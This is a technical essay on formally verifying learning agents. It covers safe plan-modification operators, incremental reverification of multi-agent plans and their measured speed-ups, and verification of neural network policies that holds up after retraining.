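The theorem divides the two-step operators according to where they put z. If z moves to a transition that already exists, the agent can take the same actions in v as before, and they lead to a state it could already reach from v, so nothing becomes newly accessible. This covers delete + generalise, specialise + generalise, and stay, which can only create a transition back to the state the agent is already in. If the second step adds a new transition to a different state, the agent may reach a part of the plan that it could not reach before. That part may contain forbidden actions that were harmless only because they were unreachable. Delete + add and specialise + add are therefore not guaranteed to be safe.

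A learner that overwrites a next state in the table preserves every invariance constraint if the new entry already appears in the same row or is the row's own state. Gordon considers this result significant because many important applications need to test only invariance constraints.

### "Eventually" constraints and new loops

None of the two-step operators is safe for response constraints. Theorem 4 rules out every operator that can introduce a new sequence with an endlessly repeating part. Such a sequence may contain the trigger, before or within the repeating part, without ever containing the response.

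Gordon's counterexample starts with a small plan that satisfies □(a → ◇d), "a is eventually followed by d". The action b takes the agent to state 2. There, e keeps it in state 2 and a moves it to state 3, on the way to d. The learner then applies stay, which deletes the transition from state 2 to state 3 and lets a keep the agent in state 2, as e does. The new plan violates the constraint because it permits b followed by a repeated forever, a sequence that contains a but never d.

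The same change cannot break any invariance constraint, because a was already accessible and nothing else has become accessible. But if someone was waiting for the agent's next step, an agent that stays where it is when it can no longer move on violates a response constraint, even though staying seems cautious.

Theorem 4 shows only that an operator *can* break a response constraint. A new loop does not break the constraint if the response occurs in the loop or if the trigger never comes before it. The agent has to reverify to find out whether the constraint still holds, and incremental algorithms can do this without starting from scratch.

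### When each agent learns separately

These results apply directly if there is one agent, or if all agents follow one joint plan. In that second case, the agent with the most computing power, such as the lander, changes the plan and sends everyone a copy. Gordon also considers agents that each keep and change their own plan. The constraints still apply to the joint plan, but each agent's learning changes only one part of it, and a change that is harmless in one agent's plan can affect the joint plan differently.

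This is because a joint transition contains only the joint actions that *all* the individual transitions allow. Suppose one agent's transition has the condition d and the other's allows b but not d. They share no joint action, so the joint plan has no corresponding transition. If the first agent generalises its condition to "d or b", both transitions allow b, and the joint plan gains a transition, perhaps to a state that was out of reach before. Similarly, stay in one agent's plan can become a move to a different state in the joint plan.

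In the expedition, suppose the lander deletes its transition from TRANSMITTING to RECEIVING and stays in TRANSMITTING instead. This gives the lander no new options. Before the change, when F delivered, I received and L transmitted, the machines went to (DELIVERING, DELIVERING, RECEIVING). Gordon points out that they now go to (DELIVERING, DELIVERING, TRANSMITTING), which used to be unreachable. From there, rover I can only deliver and the lander may transmit, which breaks P1. Rover I and the lander stay in these states for as long as the lander keeps transmitting. If it never stops, it never receives what F delivered, and P2 fails as well.

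Deletions and specialisations remain safe because shrinking one agent's transition cannot enlarge its overlap with the others' transitions. Each agent can therefore restrict its own plan without anyone having to form or recheck the joint plan.

In the table, "safe" means that an operator preserves every constraint of the class in every plan, and "check" means that it may break one.

| Operator | Invariance, one plan | Invariance, separate plans | Response, either case |
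|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | safe | safe | safe |
| Specialise | safe | safe | safe |
| Delete action | safe | safe | safe |
| Delete + generalise | safe | check | check |
| Specialise + generalise | safe | check | check |
| Stay | safe | check | check |
| Delete + add | check | check | check |
| Specialise + add | check | check | check |
| Add | check | check | check |
| Generalise | check | check | check |
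| Add action | check | check | check |
| Change (the general case) | check | check | check |

Sharing one joint plan makes three more operators safe for invariance constraints. But all the agents must receive each new version of the plan before any of them acts on it, which may be difficult if they are learning because a radio has failed.

An operator that needs a check may still break no constraints most of the time. Gordon tested random plans for three agents, with 25 or 45 states each, and ran 30 trials for each size of plan and each class of constraint. Random changes of the most general kind never broke a constraint in these trials. She attributes this to the plans her program happened to generate, and she had seen the same operator cause violations on other occasions. In similar trials with generalise, violations were common.

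The proofs also cover only the operators, none of which changes the initial states. Changing those states can make new actions accessible. For example, Gordon suggests that a stuck rover I could keep itself in DELIVERING, but adds that DELIVERING would have to become an initial state. Since the lander may start in TRANSMITTING, the new joint plan would allow a violation of P1 at the first step.

### How much can an agent learn by restriction alone?

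The most serious objection to the safe operators is that they mostly take options away. With separate plans or response constraints, they can do nothing else, and the remaining options may be worthless even if they keep all the machines busy.

Gordon's example of the lander (L) with the broken transmitter shows this. Deleting L's transmit action cannot break P1 or P2, but rover I goes to DELIVERING only when F delivers while L transmits, which now never happens. F keeps delivering to I, but I never delivers anything to L. P2 remains true because L keeps repeating a cycle of two pauses and a "receive" action, although nothing arrives.

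The change that needed no check left the expedition useless. An obvious repair is to let I move to DELIVERING when F delivers while L pauses. This is specialise + generalise, applied to the plan of I alone, so it needs a check, which it would fail. When L pauses in TRANSMITTING, it moves to PAUSING while I moves to DELIVERING. At the next step, I delivers while L pauses again, and both return to the states they started in. If this cycle repeats for ever, L never receives, which violates P2.

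Restriction still allows much of the learning an agent needs, because a plan usually leaves the agent a choice of actions and the agent has to learn which works best in its situation. If designers verify a plan with five routes to a crater, the rover can learn to use only the fastest.

The agent can also restore a route it has deleted. Although this counts as adding a transition, which is not a safe operator, the proof of Theorem 1 still works if one compares the new plan with the original plan instead of the latest one. The constraints hold however often the agent deletes and restores routes, as long as it permits itself nothing that the original plan did not permit. Gordon mentions a more general version of this idea from 1994, in which Sekar and colleagues looked for a mapping from a changed program back to the verified one. If such a mapping exists, the change is safe, but she thought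 that searching for it would probably take a lot of computation.

All of this requires an original plan broad enough to contain whatever the agent will later need. A broader plan allows more sequences, all of which must satisfy the constraints, so it is harder to find a plan that passes the first check. The designers must also foresee what the agent will need, which learning was supposed to make unnecessary.

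In her interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Spears described a lander that waits for confirmation from rover R1 before it switches from transmitting to receiving. If R1's radio fails, the lander might learn to wait for R2 instead. This replaces one condition with another, so it is not a pure restriction. If the lander stays in TRANSMITTING while it waits, the change consists of moves between existing transitions. Such moves are safe for invariance constraints if all the machines share one plan, but not if the lander has its own plan. They are not safe for response constraints in either case.

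The safe operators therefore seem best suited to an agent that has lost a capability or needs to choose better among options that designers have already verified. Gordon expected learning in the field to be mostly fine-tuning in a gradually changing environment, and limiting learning to the safe operators is more useful there than in an environment that changes suddenly. For an agent that has to learn a new skill, her theorems mainly help identify which changes need checking.

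Spears also told MIRI that she had always found formal methods hard to scale to complex problems. The safe operators avoid this difficulty, but the first check of the original plan does not.

### Do the operators describe gradient-based learning?

Spears said the main point of her paper was that knowing which operator the agent applied makes reverification much faster. Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's numerical weights by small amounts to reduce its error. A gradient step does not provide that knowledge in a usable form. One can list exactly how much each weight changed but cannot tell from the list which decisions changed, because every weight can affect how the network responds to a great many observations.

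If a policy always chooses the same action for the same observation, a gradient step is a restriction only if it leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. This assumes that the sequences in L(S) record both what the agent observed and what it did. The policy allows only one action for each observation, so an update cannot remove that action without replacing it with another. If the action changes in a situation that can occur, the update produces a sequence that was not in L(S), and L(S′) ⊆ L(S) does not hold.

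Theorem 3 does not help much either. The robot that must never drive forward when an obstacle is straight ahead does drive forward in other situations, so only the combination of this action with this observation is new. A gradient step that changes the robot's response to the obstacle makes that combination accessible, just as adding a transition can.

Many other policies assign a probability to each action and choose at random according to those probabilities. They commonly calculate the probabilities with a function called softmax, which gives every action a probability above zero. Unless something else blocks an action, such a policy permits every sequence of actions, before and after any update. The policy then fails any constraint never to take a certain action, even before learning begins, so there is no satisfied constraint of this kind for a learning operator to preserve.

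Gordon's operators therefore do not describe gradient descent, and she did not claim that they do. The comparison with an original plan applies better to neural networks. The counterpart of that plan could be a range of weights in which every network has been proved safe, and training could then change the weights freely within that range.

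## When a change might break a constraint, how much must be checked again?

An agent that adds or generalises a transition in its plan has to reverify the plan before acting on it. Gordon wrote incremental algorithms that check only what the change could have affected. In her experiments, they saved between about 2 per cent and nearly all of the verification time.

### Why a full check is slow

One small plan is quick to check, but a constraint on several agents applies to their joint plan, which has a state for every combination of the agents' own states. If agent i has |Vᵢ| states, the joint plan has |V₁| × |V₂| × … × |Vₙ| states. Five agents with ten states each have 100,000 joint states, and adding a sixth such agent raises the total to a million.

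The table for the joint plan also has a column for every joint action. If each of the five agents has three actions, there are 3⁵ = 243 joint actions and 24.3 million entries. To fill in an entry, the program looks up the next state of every agent, so the worst-case cost of building the table is proportional to

|V₁| × … × |Vₙ| × |A| × n,

where |A| is the number of joint actions and n the number of agents. Checking an invariance constraint then means visiting each entry at most once.

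Response constraints cost more. Combining the joint plan with the automaton for violating sequences multiplies the size of the table by that automaton's number of states, |P|, and each bad state that the checker meets sets off a second search for a loop. With |B| bad states, the worst case is

(|B| + 1) × |V₁| × … × |Vₙ| × |P| × |A|.

The number of bad states can grow in proportion to the number of joint states, so the amount of computation can grow with the square of the number of joint states.

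### Updating the joint plan

Gordon assumes that learning changes one entry in one agent's table, so that in state v the joint action a now leads to a different state. In the joint plan, this affects only the entries for action a in joint states where that agent is in v, so her program rewrites only those. For the five agents, that is 10,000 entries instead of 24.3 million.

In the rover expedition, suppose the lander learns to stay in TRANSMITTING, instead of moving to RECEIVING, when it transmits while rover F delivers and rover I receives. The joint table has 144 entries, and only four of them are for this combination of actions with the lander in TRANSMITTING. In two of them, rover I is in DELIVERING and cannot receive, so they stay at 0, and the program changes the other two.

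The result is the same as a full rebuild would give, but one of the agents needs extra memory to store the whole joint plan from before the change.

### Restarting the search where learning made its change

The program then has to search the new joint plan for violations. A full search would begin at the initial states, but Gordon's incremental search begins at the joint states that contain v and that the previous search reached. From these it follows only the changed action, then proceeds like a full search.

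The expedition can reach only two joint states in which the lander is in TRANSMITTING. Rover I is in RECEIVING in both, while rover F is collecting in one and delivering in the other. From either state, the changed action leads to the joint state in which rover I may deliver while the lander transmits, so the search finds this violation after following one transition.

The method is sound because any sequence that never uses the changed transition was already in the old plan, which passed its check. Any new violation must therefore occur at or after the changed transition, and the search covers everything from there on. Gordon claims soundness only for constraints on what happens later and constraints that don't depend on order. The claim doesn't cover constraints on what must have happened earlier, such as "every delivery must follow a collection".

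With invariance constraints, the search can also stop at any state that the previous search visited, because the previous search found no forbidden action reachable from there. With response constraints, the search has to go through such states again, because a state that is harmless when the agents reach it one way may lead to a violation when they reach it after a trigger.

Gordon describes the search as complete for invariance constraints. This is right for one change to a single plan, but seems to need a qualification when the agents have separate plans. If learning replaces one next state with another, the agents may lose their only route to some joint state that contains v. The search still starts from that state, because the old search reached it, and may report a violation that can no longer happen, though this is safer than missing a real one.

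The method is sound but not complete for response constraints, because Gordon's tables require deterministic automata, and no deterministic finite automaton of the type she uses can capture every violation of a response constraint. She therefore checks only that the *first* trigger in each sequence gets a response. A search that starts midway cannot determine whether a trigger is the first, so it may flag a later one that goes unanswered. This false alarm is useful, since the designer presumably wanted every trigger answered. The narrower constraint can also hide a problem, because a plan that answers the first trigger and ignores the second would pass a full check. This could not happen in her experiments, since the plans started without any triggers and she checked every change at once.

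### Testing only the new actions

If the agent generalises a transition in a single plan, it hardly needs to search. In Gordon's example, a plan has the actions a, b, c, d and e, and its transition from state 1 to state 2 has the condition a. The plan permits the sequence a, b, b, d, d, …, with d repeating forever. It satisfies the constraint "never e".

After learning, the agent can take either a or c, which adds the sequence c, b, b, d, d, … to the plan. Only c needs to be checked, to confirm that it is not e. The other actions, a, b and d, were already in the old plan, which contained no accessible e. Taking c leads to state 2, which the agent could already reach by taking a, so the change makes no other part of the plan newly accessible.

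The algorithm has two steps:

1. If the previous search never reached the state where the transition starts, it accepts the change.
2. Otherwise, it compares each newly allowed action with the forbidden ones, and accepts the change if none of them match.

This test is sound and complete for invariance constraints. Its running time is at most proportional to the number of new actions times the number of forbidden ones, however large the plan is.

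A similar test exists for response constraints. Suppose a must eventually be followed by d, and the transition from state 4 to state 5 has the condition d. One permitted sequence begins a, b, b, d. If learning changes the condition to allow c as well as d, the plan also permits a, b, b, c, and d may never come. So if every action in the old condition was a response, every new action must be one too. If the old condition included an action that was not a response, the plan satisfied the constraint even when the agent took that action, so it will still do so when the agent takes a new action that leads to the same state and is not a trigger. In both cases the test rejects any new action that is a trigger.

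This test is sound but not complete, because it examines only one transition in the plan. In the example, d might always occur later, or a might never come before state 4. Allowing c would then be harmless, but the test would still reject it. Recognising such cases would require searching the plan, which the test is meant to avoid. The test also gives no counterexample to guide a repair, so the agent has to try a different change. Gordon suggests running the slower search whenever the quick test rejects a change, which would remove these false alarms and keep the time saved on every change that passes.

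Neither test is sound when agents keep separate plans, because generalising one agent's transition can create a new transition in the joint plan. These agents need the incremental search instead.

### Where the half-billion-fold speed-up comes from

Gordon wrote the algorithms in C and timed them on a Sun Ultra 10 workstation. She used her random plans for three agents, with 25 or 45 states per agent and 12 joint actions. With 45 states per agent, the joint table has 45³ × 12 entries, or about 1.1 million. To make the plans satisfy their constraints before learning, she blocked every forbidden action or, for response constraints, every trigger. The times below are averages over 30 trials with 45-state plans and include rebuilding the joint plan where necessary.

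| Change, constraint and incremental method | Full check | Incremental check | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any change, separate plans, invariance: restarted search | 0.40 s | 0.0011 s | about 350 |
| Any change, separate plans, response: restarted search | 0.77 s | 0.093 s | about 8 |
| Generalise, one plan, invariance: test of new actions | 0.21 s | 0.000002 s | about 100,000 |
| Generalise, one plan, response: restarted search | 2,871 s | 2,424 s | about 1.2 |
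| Generalise, one plan, response: test of new actions | 2,871 s | 0.000006 s | about 480 million |

The last row is the source of the "1/2-billion-fold speedup" that Spears mentioned to Muehlhauser. It compares a 48-minute full check with a test that takes six millionths of a second. The full check took so long because it looked for every violation. It found an average of 12,553 per trial, and each bad state triggered a second search of the plan. The quick test only accepts or rejects the change.

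An agent that only needs to know whether it may use a new plan could stop a full check at the first violation. In the second row's trials, where no change caused a violation, rebuilding and fully checking the joint plan took 0.77 seconds. The quick test would be roughly 130,000 times faster than that. These trials involved a different operator, so the comparison is rough, but it seems a fairer guide to what the agent gains.

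In the fourth row, which comes from the same trials as the fifth, the restarted search saved only 16 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. It had to examine the same thousands of violations as the full check, because they all came after the change. Most of the speed in the last row therefore comes from knowing that the change generalised a single plan, and much less from leaving out the unaffected parts.

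Size made little difference to the quick tests, which took a few millionths of a second with either 25 or 45 states. The full check for response constraints went from 97 seconds to 2,871 seconds, about 30 times as long, while the number of joint states grew only 5.8-fold. The increase in time is close to the square of 5.8 (about 34), as one would expect when the number of bad states grows with the plan.

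The quick response test rejected 73 per cent of the changes at both sizes. Gordon reports that 33 per cent of its answers were false alarms with 25 states and 50 per cent with 45. Some of the false alarms arose because her plans contained no triggers. A response could be missing only if the new action was itself a trigger, so every rejection for a lost response was mistaken. Gordon responds to the false alarms by arguing that an agent can test a long series of changes in less time than one full check takes. That works for an evolutionary algorithm, which can always propose another mutation, but it is less help to a lander that has lost contact with one rover and needs a particular new transition to work with the other.

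All these plans were random, and Spears told Muehlhauser they were tiny by real-world standards. Gordon also used her methods on the rover expedition, where she reports significant speed-ups, and on a board game in which one of two players evolves its strategy.

### What the averages do not guarantee

In the worst case, the restarted search takes as long as a full one. A single new transition may lead into a large part of the plan that the agent could never reach before, all of which the search must then cover. Gordon notes the same worst case for an incremental model checker that Sokolsky and Smolka built for edited software in 1994, though it too did well in tests. An agent with one second to decide cannot count on the check finishing in time. Only the tests of new actions avoid this worst case, and they apply to a narrow set of changes.

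Gordon's algorithms are also designed for one changed entry at a time. Giving an agent a new action in some state can change many entries, and she left open whether to check these one by one or all at once. If the environment changes suddenly and an agent has to rewrite much of its plan, it may be able to skip few of the checks.

An incremental check proves that S′ ⊨ P only if S ⊨ P was true and the agent has an accurate record of what it changed. Each later check relies on the one before, so a mistake can persist. If someone edits the plan without recording the change, a violation may remain in a part that all later incremental checks skip. It is worth running a full check occasionally when the agent is idle.

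### Plans with deadlines, and repair

According to Spears, David Musliner, Michael Pelican and Robert Goldman began to build on her incremental methods in 2005. Their system, CIRCA, makes plans for machines that have to react within fixed times, and it calls a verifier repeatedly as it adds to a plan. In *Incremental Verification for On-the-Fly Controller Synthesis*, Musliner, Pelican and Goldman (2006) made the verifier keep information from one check to the next, which cut planning time by up to 97 per cent, a factor of about 33. This speedup is much smaller than Gordon's, but it applies to the whole planning process, and the proofs cover deadlines, which hers could not.

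One of their examples is the Cassini spacecraft entering orbit around Saturn. If the unit that tracks its motion breaks while the engine is burning, the spacecraft may go out of control after five units of time. CIRCA has to find an action that is certain to happen sooner. Goldman, Pelican and Musliner (2011), in *A Loop Acceleration Technique to Speed Up Verification of Automatically-Generated Plans*, describe how it proceeds:

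1. It picks a reachable state that has no action yet and decides which dangerous events it must forestall there.
2. It chooses an action and runs the verifier on the unfinished plan, treating all states without an action as safe.
3. If the verifier finds a path to failure, CIRCA uses the states on that path to decide which earlier choice to revise.
4. It repeats this until every reachable state has an action.

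While the plan is unfinished, the check may miss a failure, but any failure it reports is real. It is therefore complete but not yet sound, the reverse of Gordon's quick response test. Missing a failure at this stage does no harm as long as the machine waits for the final check, which is both sound and complete.

The third step supplies some of what Gordon left open, since it turns a counterexample into a repair, but a long counterexample is of little use for this. When a fast cycle of reactions runs alongside a slow process, the verifier may go round the cycle thousands of times and treat each round as a new situation. In one spacecraft problem, a single check took 164 seconds and returned a counterexample of 20,002 states. Goldman and colleagues changed the verifier to recognise and compress such cycles. The counterexample shrank to six states, and the system solved the entire planning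 problem in under a tenth of a second. In another problem, planning took 3.6 seconds instead of more than 4,000. At the time, Goldman and colleagues had only an informal argument that the compression is correct.

### When something other than the plan changes

CIRCA's proofs depend on a description of the environment, and Gordon's algorithms assume that only the plan changes. But a machine may also learn that the world differs from its model, for instance that the wind is stronger than its designers thought. Bai, Mallik and colleagues (2019) point out in *Incremental Abstraction Computation for Symbolic Controller Synthesis in a Changing Environment* that the usual way of constructing provably correct controllers must start from scratch after any such change. They recompute only part of the model instead. The constraint can also change, and the Caltech thesis *Incremental Control Synthesis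 for Robotics in the Presence of Temporal Logic Specifications* gives algorithms that update a robot's strategy when it does.

Gordon left out plans that involve chance, and progress on them has been narrower. *Magnifier* (2019), a study of automated traffic control, cites a method for incrementally verifying probabilistic models while a system runs, but the method only handles changes to the model's parameters. Ulusoy, Wongpiromsarn and Belta, in *Incremental Control Synthesis in Probabilistic Environments with Temporal Logic Constraints*, address the growth in the number of joint states when a robot operates among agents that move at random. They compute a policy, check it against the agents not yet included, and discard unnecessary states. This saves computation because checking a policy takes less work than computing one.

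The savings still depend on how much a change affects. *Verse* (2023), a Python library for verifying scenarios with several moving agents, took 470 seconds to verify one scenario with eight agents. Incremental verification reduced the time for repeated and slightly modified versions, with the largest savings when nothing had changed. According to *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a full recheck after every change may be the right choice for small plans.

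Much of the research that followed Gordon's took a different approach. Spears told Muehlhauser of three main offshoots, at NASA Ames, SRI International and the University of Southern California. The NASA group compared an adaptive system's behaviour with a reference model while the system ran. The work at SRI began with model checking and later moved toward the same approach. The University of Southern California group checked constraints on plans that people and software agents carry out together.

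Incremental reverification also requires knowing what changed. *Runtime Semantic Discovery for Evolving Action Alphabets* (2026) deals with systems without a list of changes, where a monitor receives only a stream of actions, some of them new. Its method tries to infer from the surrounding actions whether a new action plays the same role as a familiar one. If that inference is wrong, the monitor may apply the constraint to the wrong actions.

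## Can a trained neural network be proved to obey a constraint, and does the proof survive retraining?

A list of changed weights does not show which of a neural network's decisions changed, so checking whether a retrained network still obeys a constraint requires analysing the network itself. Verification tools can do this for single decisions, and some of that work can be reused after the next round of training.

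Let f be the network, X a set of inputs and Y the set of forbidden outputs. The constraint is that f(x) is not in Y for any x in X. For the robot with an obstacle straight ahead, X would contain all the laser readings the sensor might return in that situation, and Y would contain every output that gives "forward" the highest score. X has infinitely many members, so tests cannot cover all of it, but a proof can. But the designer has to choose X, and the proof does not apply to an obstacle that produces readings outside it.

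### Why exact answers can take so long

Most of the networks that verifiers handle consist largely of ReLUs, units that compute ReLU(z) = max(0, z) and so either pass their input on unchanged or output zero. Choosing one of these two behaviors for each ReLU makes the whole network a linear function. Linear programming can then determine whether any input in X leads to an output in Y, provided that linear inequalities describe both sets. An exact solver works through the combinations of behaviors until it finds a violation or has ruled them all out. This method is sound and complete, but n ReLUs have up to 2ⁿ combinations.

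Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-hard, as Marzari and colleagues recount. This means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the network, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The reason is that ReLUs can imitate logic. If a and b are each 0 or 1, then 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) equals 1 when at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Similarly, 1 − a stands for "not a". A network can therefore represent any logical formula, and asking whether it can ever output 1 amounts to asking whether anything satisfies the formula, which is the classic NP-hard problem. (A full proof also has to deal with inputs between 0 and 1.)

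NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. Katz's group tested its solver on ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has 300 ReLUs, and so up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations of active and inactive ReLUs. The solver could still prove properties of these networks because it ruled out most combinations without examining each one.

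### Bounds instead of exact answers

A cheaper approach calculates limits on what the network can output. Suppose a tiny network takes a number x between 0.4 and 0.6 and computes

h₁ = ReLU(2x − 1), h₂ = ReLU(1 − 2x), y = h₁ + h₂ − 0.3.

The constraint is that y must always be below 0.

Interval bound propagation computes lower and upper limits for each layer of the network in turn. Here 2x − 1 lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 0.2. The same is true of h₂, which puts y between −0.3 and 0.1. Because the upper limit is above 0, these bounds don't prove that the network obeys the constraint. y actually stays well below 0.1, because h₁ and h₂ are never positive at the same time. The method misses this because it bounds h₁ and h₂ separately, although both depend on the same x.

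Splitting the range at 0.5 solves the problem. If x is at most 0.5, then h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 0.2, so y is at most −0.1. If x is at least 0.5, then h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 0.2, so y is again at most −0.1. The constraint holds on both halves and therefore over the whole range.

Let R(X) be the set of outputs that the bounds allow. It contains every output the network can produce and perhaps some that it cannot.

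- If R(X) and Y have no member in common, the constraint holds.
- If R(X) lies entirely inside Y, every input in X violates the constraint.
- If R(X) lies partly inside Y, the bounds do not settle the question, and the verifier has to tighten them.

Marzari and colleagues define a violation in this setting as R(X) lying inside Y. A network that does not meet this definition may still be unsafe, because R(X) can partly overlap Y. The network is proved safe only if R(X) and Y do not overlap at all.

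Verifiers tighten the bounds by branch and bound. They split the set of inputs, or split on whether a ReLU passes its input on or outputs zero, and bound each piece separately. Splitting on every ReLU gives an exact answer, so the method is complete, but the number of pieces can again grow exponentially.

Tighter bounds reduce the need for splitting. A linear relaxation replaces each ReLU with straight lines above and below it, which keeps the bounds in terms of x. In the example, h₁ is at most x − 0.4 and h₂ is at most 0.6 − x. Adding these bounds cancels x and leaves 0.2, which shows without any split that y is at most −0.1.

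### How large a network can be verified?

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a yearly competition in which several groups compare their verification tools. Seven tools remained to the end of the 2025 competition, which had 16 regular and 9 extended sets of problems. The time limits for the problems in one set could total at most six hours, enough for 100 problems at 3.6 minutes each. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors.

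The best tool on each set of problems gets 100 points for that set, however many problems it leaves unsolved, so the ranking does not show what share of problems verifiers can solve. Kaulen and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

The competition's rules also account for possible verifier errors. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. When tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce a counterexample, which anyone can check by running the network. A claim that no counterexample exists is harder to check and depends on the verifier being free of bugs. It may also depend on exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their results. PyRAT, which came third, takes this rounding into account.

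For reinforcement learning, Marzari and colleagues compared verification tools on small policies for tasks such as avoiding other aircraft (ACAS Xu), balancing a pole and landing a simulated spacecraft. Many tools performed similarly on ACAS Xu. On the other policies, the tools based on bounds outperformed the exact solvers as the number of constraints to check grew.

Finding *all* the inputs that lead to a forbidden action would help designers decide where to retrain, but it takes much longer. On VCAS, another aircraft benchmark, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate one took 12.8 seconds and found 90.8 per cent of the unsafe region. The approximate result can still guide repairs, but it does not prove that the remaining inputs are safe, because it misses about a tenth of the unsafe region.

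Policies with memory are even harder to verify. Their response to an observation depends on what the agent has already experienced, so a checker must cover every internal state that a real history could produce. Standard bounds tend to include states that no history produces, which leads to false alarms.

For single decisions by small policies, then, verification is a practical tool. It is a weaker basis for promises about whole journeys.

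### From one decision to a trajectory

To rule out a collision several steps later, a checker starts with the set of possible initial states. It bounds the actions the policy may choose in those states, then uses the environment model to bound the next states. It repeats this for as many steps as the constraint covers and checks that no set contains a forbidden state.

Errors in the bounds can build up quickly. Suppose a vehicle is d metres from the centre of its lane, and its policy moves it by −0.5d at each step, so the distance halves every time. If the vehicle starts within 1 metre of the centre, separate intervals for its position and its movement give a limit of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 metres after one step. After ten steps, the calculated limit is about 58 metres, although the vehicle is within a millimetre of the centre. Linear bounds avoid the error here because they account for how the movement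 depends on the position. In more complex systems they only reduce it, and the checker has to split the states into smaller and smaller sets.

Verification takes more computation when the constraint is written in temporal logic, because the checker has to track the environment and an automaton for the constraint together, much as Gordon's checker did with plans. Marzari and colleagues consider exact verification of this type intractable when the state has many dimensions or the horizon is long. They also found no standard benchmarks for verification over many steps, so it is hard to say what the methods can handle.

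A certificate can replace the step-by-step calculation. A barrier function B assigns a number to every state and meets three conditions:

1. B(s) ≤ 0 for every initial state s.
2. B(s) > 0 for every forbidden state s.
3. If B(s) ≤ 0, then B(s′) ≤ 0 for any state s′ that the policy can reach from s in one step.

The agent starts in a state where B is at most 0 and can never leave the set of such states, so it never reaches a forbidden state. This proves that an invariance constraint holds indefinitely. If the lane ends 1 metre from the centre, B(d) = |d| − 1 is a barrier function for the vehicle.

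Only the third condition depends on the policy, so only that one needs checking again after retraining. Suppose the new policy moves the vehicle by −kd. The next position is (1 − k)d, and the old certificate still works if k is between 0 and 2. If k = 2.5, the vehicle overcorrects, and one that starts at the edge of the lane ends up 1.5 metres from the centre on the other side.

A Lyapunov function is a certificate that the system approaches a goal. Its value must shrink at every step until the system reaches the goal. For the vehicle, d² shrinks at every step if k is strictly between 0 and 2, which proves that the vehicle will eventually come arbitrarily close to the centre. With k = 2, the vehicle swings from one side to the other forever, so the invariance constraint holds but the "eventually" constraint fails.

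Such a function may be impossible to write down for a complicated system, so researchers train a neural network to serve as one. Training makes the conditions hold at the states in the training data, but they may be violated at states in between. The certificate therefore has to be verified too, and the third condition involves the policy, the environment model and the certificate together. Progress on this depends partly on the same tools. In the VNN-COMP report, the α,β-CROWN team says a new technique can cut the running time for verifying neural Lyapunov functions by more than half.

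A learned certificate is worth the effort if it stays valid through several changes to the policy. If retraining breaks the third condition, the designers can train a new certificate, but they then have to verify all three conditions again.

### What remains of the proof after retraining

Suppose retraining changes the weight on h₁ from 1 to w in the network with x between 0.4 and 0.6, so that y = w·h₁ + h₂ − 0.3. In the left half of the range, h₁ is always 0, so w has no effect and the old proof still holds. In the right half, h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 0.2. For any positive w, y is then at most 0.2w − 0.3, which is below 0 exactly when w is below 1.5. The verifier has to redo only this short calculation to determine whether the constraint still holds.

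Changes nearer the input affect more of the proof. If retraining turns h₁ into ReLU(2x − 0.95) and leaves w at 1, h₁ is no longer 0 everywhere in the left half. The verifier can reuse the old split, but it must calculate new bounds for both halves. The new bounds show that y is at most −0.05 in each.

Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, built a tool called IVAN on this idea. When a verifier proves a constraint by branch and bound, its splits form a tree. The root is the whole problem, and the leaves are the pieces on which the bounds succeeded. Given an updated network with the same architecture, IVAN proceeds as follows:

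1. It takes the old tree and removes splits that did little to improve the bounds.
2. It calculates new bounds for each remaining leaf, using the new weights.
3. If the bounds fail on a leaf, it splits that leaf further, giving preference to the kinds of split that worked well before.

In the paper's example, verifying a network with four ReLUs from scratch takes nine rounds of bounding. Starting from the leaves of the old tree cuts this to five, and also removing an unhelpful split cuts it to three.

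IVAN's proof for the new network does not rely on any conclusion about the old one, so the method remains sound and complete however much the weights have changed. A large change only makes the old tree less useful. Ugare and colleagues also prove that the same splits will still work if the change stays within certain limits.

On average, IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as a full check for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for ACAS Xu. The largest speedup was 43 times. These gains are much smaller than most of Gordon's because retraining usually alters weights in many layers. IVAN therefore has to recalculate every bound and saves time mainly on the search for good splits, whereas Gordon's algorithms could skip checking most of a plan because learning had altered one entry. Many of the updates IVAN is meant for, such as storing the weights with fewer digits, are also intended to preserve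 the network's behaviour, so the gains may be smaller for an agent that learns to behave differently.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes another way to save work, in which the verifier records combinations of splits it has proved impossible and uses them to prune later searches. But a combination that is impossible with the old weights may become possible with new ones, so reusing these records after retraining would need a separate justification.

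A twofold or fourfold speed-up helps when an agent retrains once a month and can wait for the result, but it helps little if the agent updates its weights every second and must act between updates.

### Keeping the weights within a proved range

The calculation with w can also help a learner that has no time for checks. Let v be the weight on h₂. The left half needs v to be below 1.5, just as the right half needs w to be. Every network with both weights below 1.5 therefore satisfies the constraint, so nobody has to predict which one training will produce. After each update, the learner can reset either weight to 1.49 if it has gone above that, and leave all the other weights alone. An update with this correction is in effect a safe learning operator, because it keeps the constraint true however often the agent applies it.

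*Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) uses ranges of this kind to reduce the number of checks. Its method calculates which outputs are possible when every weight can vary within an interval. This result holds until a weight leaves its interval, and the verifier then builds new intervals around the current weights. If only the last layer changes, as with w, the verifier can also reuse its results for the earlier layers.

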